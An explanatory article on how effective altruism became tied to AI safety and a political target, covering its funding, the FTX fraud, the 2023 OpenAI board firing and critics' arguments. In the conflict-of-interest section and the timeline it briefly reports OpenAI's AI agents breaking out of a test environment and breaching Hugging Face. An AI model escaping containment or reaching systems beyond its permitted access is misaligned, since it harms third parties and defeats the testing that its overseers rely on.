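# Effective altruism as a political target in the debate over AI safety

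## Effective altruism and how it became tied to AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. It began in 2009 among philosophers at Oxford, with a pledge to give money to effective charities. Its donors and members later helped build the field of AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Since 2022, critics of many kinds have used EA's name against organisations that warn about AI, and in September 2026 Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name.

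### The pledge and the three causes

In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities, and found that friends and colleagues wanted to do the same. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, according to the organisation's *Our history*. Members pledge to give 10% of their lifetime earnings. By March 2022 more than 7,000 people in 95 countries had signed, and the University of Oxford (2022) put their pledges at over $2.5 billion. Recorded donations are much lower. Giving What We Can (2026) counts 10,000 pledgers and a little over $500 million in recorded donations from them and its other donors, but it has donation records for only about 30% of the pledgers.

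*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with members of the movement and with scientists in three fields it funds. It describes the movement's usual method for deciding where money should go as ranking causes by importance (how large the problem is), tractability (whether anyone can make headway on it) and neglectedness (how little others already spend). The aim is to judge how much good the next dollar would do, which can differ a lot from the good done by the average dollar. The rankings can change with new evidence. In 2012, for example, Giving What We Can lowered its estimate for deworming pills, until then a favourite, after errors came to light in the figures behind it.

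Effective altruism's first cause was global poverty. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by two former hedge-fund employees, published rankings of charities, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets, has ranked near the top for over 15 years. Farmed animals became the second cause largely through the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation* and had argued since 1972 that people in rich countries must help the poor. The third cause is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This cause includes work on AI safety and engineered pandemics.

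Effective altruism still funds its older causes. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, and TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that about half would go to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. This is a one-off surge. EA Funds, a grantmaker inside the movement, noted that Coefficient Giving had raised the commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. Still, the amount is hard to reconcile with the view that effective altruism is an AI lobby with a charitable front.

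### The longtermist argument for AI safety

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a leading moral priority. The word dates from 2017. The thought is older, as an early signer of the pledge points out in *The sad decline of effective altruism*: Derek Parfit set it out in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984, and Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, wrote on existential risks in 2002. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

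1. A person's welfare counts the same whenever that person lives.
2. If humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than live now.
3. An existential catastrophe would kill or ruin the people alive at the time, and would also mean that those future people never live, or live badly.
4. Advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe if nobody finds a way to keep it under human control.
5. Work done now can lower that risk, and few people do it.
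6. So a dollar spent on AI safety may do more good, in expectation, than a dollar spent on bednets.

A benefit "in expectation" is its size multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a donor has $10 million and bednets save one life for every $5,000. Bednets would then save 2,000 lives. Suppose also that spending the money on AI safety research instead would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that 8 trillion people will live if humanity survives. The research would then save 8,000 lives in expectation, four times as many as bednets. This advantage depends on counting future people. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the research would save eight lives in expectation.

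If AI safety research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation among people already alive, so a donor can support it without accepting longtermism. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Someone who believes that and thinks the danger is substantial can fear for their own children, and refuting longtermism would not refute their case for the research.

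Both versions are weakest on the probability, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. One member who gives mostly to malaria charities told Taillandier and colleagues that such figures were "kind of like magic numbers". A graduate student in computer science told them that the arguments about AI had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew of machine learning, and that thinking about population ethics (how much the welfare of possible people matters) had persuaded him. A sceptic will find it significant that he was persuaded by the moral premise and accepted the technical one afterwards.

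Effective altruists have disagreed about these priorities from early on. Singer had reservations about ranking existential risk above poverty, and a researcher at the movement's main funder described a "disconnect" between the leaders, who had moved towards such risks, and everyone else. Knowing that someone is an effective altruist is therefore not enough to know what they think about AI.

### How the ties formed

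The main funder was slow to take up AI. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined to recommend the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that had been preparing for superhuman AI since 2000. By 2015 he had changed his mind and was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Taillandier and colleagues trace his change of mind to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise and that a funder could help create one.

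The best-known grant followed in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy took no equity but wanted influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member. According to the grant page, the case for the money "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a smaller grant to MIRI that year, of $3.75 million over three years.

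Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research from 2016 to 2023, according to Taillandier and colleagues. The funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers, and says it is on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures add up to nearly $800 million by the end of 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion by the end of 2026. The total is rough, because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work and many commitments run over several years. Multi-year commitments presumably also explain how $1 billion for AI and $1 billion for global health fit into a year's giving of $2 billion. The funder has given about $7 billion to all causes since 2014.

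The movement supplied people as well as money. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers that do the most good, steers readers towards AI safety. Coefficient Giving still sends newcomers to 80,000 Hours and to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships, advice on careers in AI policy, and grants to two research centres, GovAI and Georgetown University's CSET. Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits for the field, supports university groups and runs a large research training programme, workshops and a residency. People from the movement can help a student at every stage from a campus reading group to a paid job in AI safety.

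Effective altruists meet at yearly conferences, argue on the same forums and often share houses. Open Philanthropy's page on its grant to OpenAI discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped to found the AI company Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), many members have gone to work at AI companies because they believe AI could do humanity great good but could also destroy it.

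### How close is close?

"Linked to effective altruism" can mean four quite different things.

An organisation is most closely tied to effective altruism when members of the movement founded it to pursue the movement's aims. Forethought, MacAskill's current research group on preparing for advanced AI, is a clear example, as is the fund for AI projects that EA Funds started in 2026.

More often the movement's donors pay for work that others do. Coefficient Giving has committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The movement also funds MIRI, which existed before it. A grant is stronger evidence of a funder's influence when it makes up a larger share of the recipient's budget. Open Philanthropy conceded in a footnote to the OpenAI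 grant that an organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may become "accountable primarily to us". This is much less of a concern with the $2.5 million it gave in 2025 to RAND, a large think tank with many other sponsors.

An organisation has an even looser tie if it employs some members of the movement among many other people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all belong in this group, though Anthropic's early ties were deeper than a few hires. Other organisations share the movement's worry about AI but have no connection to it through money or staff. Sharing the worry is weak evidence of a tie because the worry is now so common. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Even critics of the movement can share the worry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams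 (2026), who wants AI development stopped, urges "humanists" to take the lead because he thinks the movement is too close to the companies.

OpenAI is an example of how poorly a link to effective altruism predicts conduct. It took $30 million from the movement's largest funder, gave that funder's chief a board seat and hired many of the movement's members. Yet its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says the committee set out to discourage AI regulation.

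### One label, three uses

Writers who call a person or a group "effective altruist" may be describing a belief, which can be checked by finding out whether the person signed the pledge, wrote in defence of the philosophy or accepted the name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, uses the term this way when he reports that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

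The label can also indicate where funding comes from. Fortune (2025) reported in November on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech culture researcher who traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors in the movement. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the nonprofit as close to the AI safety movement, which gives readers some indication of where the money comes from. Grant records can confirm or refute such claims about funding, though they don't show what a recipient believes.

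Other attacks on effective altruism are plain abuse. The US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and any other disliked name would have served as well. On the left, the philosopher Émile Torres calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres also gives lengthy reasons that deserve an answer, but the word "cult" adds nothing to them.

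The label "effective altruist" misleads when a writer proves it in one sense and then uses it in another. For example, a writer may cite a grant record, which shows only that the recipient received money, then claim that the recipient shares the donor's philosophy, and finally call the recipient a fanatic.

### Conflict of interest and guilt by association

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on stands to gain or lose by what they conclude. That person may still be right, but outsiders have less reason to take their word for it and more reason to ask for disclosure and a second opinion. Karnofsky's living arrangements were a conflict of this sort, and Open Philanthropy was right to disclose them. Its decision in August 2017 to generally stop publishing such disclosures with its grants was less proper.

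A harder case arose in July 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, one of which was Redwood Research, which held a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving may well have a financial interest in less alarm about AI, although critics of the movement tend to assume that such money buys more of it. It holds AI investments and has promised future equity from them to fund bednets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a grantmaker in the field suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and another large donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, depends on AI. TNW concluded that if AI shares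 fall, the budget for scrutinising AI falls with them. None of this shows that Redwood got anything wrong, but it is a reason to publish the evidence, so that readers need not rely on Redwood's word.

Guilt by association means treating a link to a discredited person or group as evidence against a claim or an organisation. Such a link has no bearing on whether the claim is true. For example, Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous donor, committed fraud, but his fraud is not evidence about whether an AI system will deceive its makers.

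Effective altruism and concern about AI safety often appear together. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the AI companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replied that Coxon had feared AI long before he took the job, and that the movement's network had helped to stage the resignation. The press had described Coxon as an engineer frightened by the work itself. If he was already afraid when he joined, his warning is weaker evidence of what people see inside the companies. But Coxon's ties to the movement have no bearing on whether the companies are in fact gambling with human survival.

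### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- **March 2022:** The University of Oxford reports that Giving What We Can has passed $2.5 billion in pledges.
- **November 2022:** FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapses.
- **2 November 2023:** A New York jury convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud.
- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
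- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million.
- **November 2025:** David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, says that public distrust of AI is manufactured.
- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face.
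- **Early September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **14 September 2026:** President Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax".
- **Mid-September 2026:** The Defense Department and its officials attack effective altruism by name.
- **4 October 2026:** Tani reports the $10 million for journalism about AI.
- **October 2026:** Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, meets for the first time and orders a report on AI risk.
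- **October 2026:** Leading the Future reports no new donations for the previous quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin.
- **By 26 November 2026:** Anthropic has sold shares to the public, as Chen notes.

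## Two scandals used against the whole movement: FTX and the OpenAI board

Critics who argue that effective altruism leads to harm usually point to one of two events. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had stolen billions from customers. Critics cite this as evidence that effective altruists excuse wrongdoing for good ends. A year later OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to the movement, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Critics say the firing shows that effective altruists will wreck a company for their beliefs.

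### The fraud at FTX

FTX let customers trade cryptocurrencies and held their deposits. Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a firm that traded for its own profit. He falsely told customers that FTX kept their money separate and gave Alameda no privileges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* (2024) describes how he had FTX's code changed so that Alameda could take out practically any amount. The customers' money went toward investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans.

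In November 2022 the trade outlet CoinDesk published a balance sheet suggesting that Alameda relied heavily on FTT, a token FTX had created, as Fortune (2024) recounts. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay, and it filed for bankruptcy. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried that December. A New York jury convicted him on seven counts a year later, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

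### Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement

The fullest account of these ties is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a March 2023 investigation that draws on emails, internal documents and interviews with seven people. In 2013, William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street.

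In late 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. They planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Luke Ding, a donor in the movement, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million in cryptocurrency. Almost all the early employees were effective altruists, and one of them remembers the pitch to recruits as "this is an EA thing". Bankman-Fried also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019.

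Torres writes that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. This is close to the truth, because the movement gave him his career plan, first staff and starting capital.

### The Future Fund and the money that went back

In early 2022 Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher from the movement, ran it. The fund gave away more than $160 million in less than nine months. Open Philanthropy had taken eight years to direct $270 million to AI safety, though the Future Fund's total also covers other causes. More than $33 million of the Future Fund's money went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute.

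AI safety was one of the fund's main causes. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, and the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, received $1.25 million. Separately, FTX and Alameda bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic as an investment.

When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can demand back gifts it made while insolvent, even from recipients who knew nothing of any fraud. The Alignment Research Center offered to return its grant before anyone forced it to, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's lawyers went to court in 2023 to find out what the Center for AI Safety had done with the money it received. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, all that it had received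 from FTX in 2022. FTX had bought shares in Anthropic rather than giving it a grant. The bankrupt company's managers sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the profit helped repay FTX's customers.

### What the movement's leaders knew

In April 2018, four of Alameda's managers tried to remove Bankman-Fried by offering to buy him out if he resigned. In a document they had prepared, which TIME obtained, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of keeping bad results from investors. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. Bankman-Fried refused. All four managers resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left with them.

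Around that time Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, according to four people who knew of the conversations. One leader complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, says that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay and was with her at the time, so this account comes from a partisan who heard only one side of the call. There is much better evidence that the movement's leaders had heard the complaints. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported on the quarrel soon after the collapse.

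The movement's leaders almost certainly did not know about the fraud in 2018, because FTX did not exist until the spring of 2019 and prosecutors date the fraud from that year. The people who warned them told TIME that they had no evidence of specific crimes and did not foresee anything so large. Nobody has accused the leaders of breaking the law. Professional investors, who had strong reasons to look closely, put $1.7 billion into FTX and also missed the fraud.

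But MacAskill, unlike the investors, had heard from the managers who resigned. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him an offer to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. Even without suspecting a crime, he had reason to answer more carefully. He also had a conflict of interest, because organisations connected to him were receiving tens of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried. A former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

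Some of the movement's leaders did overlook dishonesty in Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money they wanted for good causes, and this supports part of the charge. But universities, museums and political parties have also kept rich donors they had reason to distrust, without using expected value to justify it.

The movement has investigated itself twice, and neither investigation would satisfy a sceptic. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism looked into its dealings with Alameda. One person it contacted told TIME that MacAskill had conducted part of the inquiry, although he was Bankman-Fried's friend and mentor. In December 2022 Effective Ventures commissioned an outside investigation, which MacAskill and Beckstead both cited when they declined to answer TIME's questions. The charity later announced that the law firm Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud, but it did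 not publish the firm's report. That finding does not explain why the leaders discounted the warnings of 2018, which is what members of the movement most needed to know.

In his first response, MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He apologized for having been fooled but did not mention that people had tried to warn him.

### Did the ethics invite the fraud?

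Effective altruists compare actions by the good they can expect from them. If nothing else counts, a theft is acceptable whenever the thief has a good enough use for the money and a low enough chance of getting caught. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, told the jury that Bankman-Fried reasoned much like this. He called himself a utilitarian, she said, and did not think that rules against lying and stealing held up. At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had weighed "the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability" against the gain (*Judge Sentences FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 Years in Prison*, 2024), and that he regretted making "a very bad bet" (No BS Bitcoin, *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud*).

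This worry has some mathematical basis. Suppose a trader can stake his whole fortune on a bet that doubles it 60% of the time and wipes it out 40% of the time. Each bet multiplies his expected fortune by 1.2 (0.6 × 2), so if he cares only about the expected total, he should keep betting. After ten bets, his expected fortune is about six times his starting fortune (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), but he has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left (0.6¹⁰). Most people would stop early, because a second billion would add little to their own lives. Someone who is earning to give has less reason to stop, since the second billion buys nearly as many bednets as the first.

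Earning to give can therefore justify bigger gambles than a selfish trader would take. Justifying gambles with other people's deposits requires a further step. Torres thinks the movement had already taken that step when MacAskill argued that people could do good by working for "immoral organizations" and donating their pay. But someone who works at a bank he dislikes and donates his salary has not stolen from anyone. MacAskill had also warned against the further step in *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, writing that history is full of people who did bad things while believing they were doing good.

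The behaviour of Alameda's staff is better evidence than published warnings, which a critic can fairly say are easy to write. The managers who confronted Bankman-Fried in 2018 were mostly effective altruists too, and they gave up their jobs over his dishonesty. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on Alameda, had to leave the United States. If the movement's ethics taught people to excuse fraud in a good cause, these managers were the people best placed to do so.

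Bankman-Fried's spending doesn't suggest that he stole for charity, either. The Future Fund's $160 million is about 2% of the $8 billion that customers lost, and he was also buying property in the Bahamas. He may have meant to give away far more later, as he always said, but nobody can check that.

Judge Kaplan attributed the gambling to Bankman-Fried's character. "It's his nature," he said, and he traced it back at least as far as Jane Street. This doesn't entirely rule out the philosophy's influence, because Bankman-Fried had taken the job at Jane Street after MacAskill's advice. The evidence shows at most that expected-value reasoning gave a reckless and dishonest man a flattering account of what he was doing, and gave the people around him a reason to want him to succeed.

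Critics are still using the case in 2026. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, appears under a photograph of Bankman-Fried with a caption that calls him the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy". A White House memo also mentions him. Torres opens an article about Anthropic's sale of shares with him. This comparison is a sound warning about charities and their donors, though it implies nothing about whether Anthropic's founders are honest. Torres expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars from people at Anthropic. If that happens, effective altruists will again depend on a few very rich donors whom they know personally and would rather not doubt, and they will need better ways of hearing complaints about a donor than they had in 2018.

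### The firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Three of the six directors worked at the company. Altman and Greg Brockman ran it, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

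On 17 November the other four removed Altman as chief executive and took both him and Brockman off the board. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Altman had his job back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

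The board's silence let others explain the firing. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm held a stake in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. Chris Lehane, a crisis manager who was helping Altman, insisted that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup. McCauley later testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them of "an evil coup". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* noted one director's "deep ties" to the movement, but blamed the outcome on the power of money.

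The theory had some basis. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. Effective altruists were known for fearing advanced AI, and OpenAI was building it faster than anyone. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud only fifteen days before the firing, so most readers who had heard of the movement knew it as his philosophy.

### What the review and the witnesses said

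The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately. The directors had fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that they had acted within their powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

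The finding that safety had nothing to do with the firing is awkward for anyone who calls it a coup by believers, since it comes from a company that had just taken Altman back. But OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome that finding. Outsiders can't check it, because WilmerHale produced no written report, and six people close to the inquiry alleged that OpenAI had designed the inquiry to limit transparency (*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 article in *The New Yorker*).

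Sworn testimony has since filled many of the gaps. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers questioned most of the people involved. In his deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. At least one of the directors had asked for the memo, most likely D'Angelo. Sutskever thought Altman should be removed and had been considering this for at least a year, while he waited for a board without a majority of Altman's friends.

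The trial followed in the spring of 2026. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the decision, and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). By her account, the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. She also said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also described Altman misleading another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

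Perhaps the most damaging witness was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, because she had helped bring Altman back. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that this was untrue (Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo had a section on what looks like the same episode. He admitted in his deposition that he knew of it only from Murati, so her testimony is much stronger evidence than his.

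Altman disputes all this. When Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them, he said he did not agree (The Mendocino Voice). He also doubted that concerns about his candour were the board's "full reason" for firing him, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning (Daily Journal).

### How many directors acted on the movement's ideas?

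Two of the four directors who removed Altman had known ties to effective altruism. They could not have removed him without the other two, Sutskever and D'Angelo, because Altman and Brockman held two of the board's six seats and the plan needed all four remaining votes. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo has a known tie to the movement. Sutskever started the effort and wrote a memo making the case against Altman. D'Angelo probably asked him to put that case in writing, and was still a director after Altman's return. Judging by the memo, the two men's reasons for removing Altman were about his honesty.

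Toner and McCauley may still have judged Altman more harshly because of what they believed about AI. McCauley testified that the board was worrying about its oversight when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who thinks a company might build something catastrophic will be less patient with a chief executive who misleads the board about safety reviews, so these beliefs probably mattered. But a director without them would also have had cause to act. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no nonprofit board should accept unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the principle is not controversial.

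Two episodes from the days after the firing give the accusers stronger evidence. The first was a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The remark horrified people who had spent years building the company. But it was a defensible reading of her duty, since OpenAI's nonprofit existed to serve humanity and had no obligation to survive. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, though he was sure these were not among them. WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise OpenAI. They misjudged what the staff would do, which is different from being willing to destroy the company.

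The second was a proposal to merge with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "very unhappy about it" and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly said that she did not arrange the call and that Sutskever is wrong to say the other directors favoured a merger. She has not denied that the call took place.

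When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever, she asked him to confirm a chain of ties from Toner through Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, and from Karnofsky through his wife, Daniela Amodei, to Anthropic. She then asked about an article Toner had published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to write.

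Each step in the lawyer's chain is accurate or nearly so, and together they describe a real conflict of interest. A director with such ties should have left any talks with Anthropic to others. But the chain is weak evidence about the firing itself. The merger talks came after the vote, lasted "extremely briefly" and failed over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever said nothing to suggest that anyone had planned them beforehand, and he disliked the idea of a merger so much that he is very unlikely to have helped remove Altman to bring one about.

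The best criticism of the directors has little to do with effective altruism. Sutskever's memo rested largely on screenshots and stories from Murati. He had not checked them with the other people involved and did not recall the board discussing whether to check them. He now thinks the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced".

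## Criticism from the left and from AI safety advocates

Left-wing critics attacked effective altruism's work on AI almost four years before the Trump administration did. They object to the movement's priorities, its intellectual origins, and the comfort they think it offers billionaires. Other critics share the movement's fear of AI but complain that it has grown too friendly with the AI companies to restrain them.

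### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, according to Time. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving the research agenda in AI. Wired published the essay on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

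Her essay is an early version of what is now called the distraction argument:

1. AI systems already harm people, for example by reproducing racial bias.
2. The money, talent and attention available for reducing harm from AI are limited.
3. Effective altruism steers them towards preventing an apocalypse that may never come. Its donors fund that work, and 80,000 Hours listed AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers.
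4. So the people AI harms today get less help than they otherwise would.

Gebru also made a graver charge, that the movement's money was fuelling a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

Coefficient Giving, the movement's biggest funder, now spends most of its money on long-term risks. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts about $840 million in grants from the organization in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health.

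Victims of biased software did not necessarily lose out, however. If these donors had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have spent the money on malaria or farmed animals, their other causes. The people who would have slept under the bednets have the best claim to have lost something. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes this complaint, arguing that the movement drew people in with charities for the global poor and then turned to AI. Some members are unhappy too. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The funding trend, at least, has since reversed. Coefficient Giving expected to send roughly $1 billion to GiveWell's charities in 2026, more than six times Jacobin's figure for global health in 2025.

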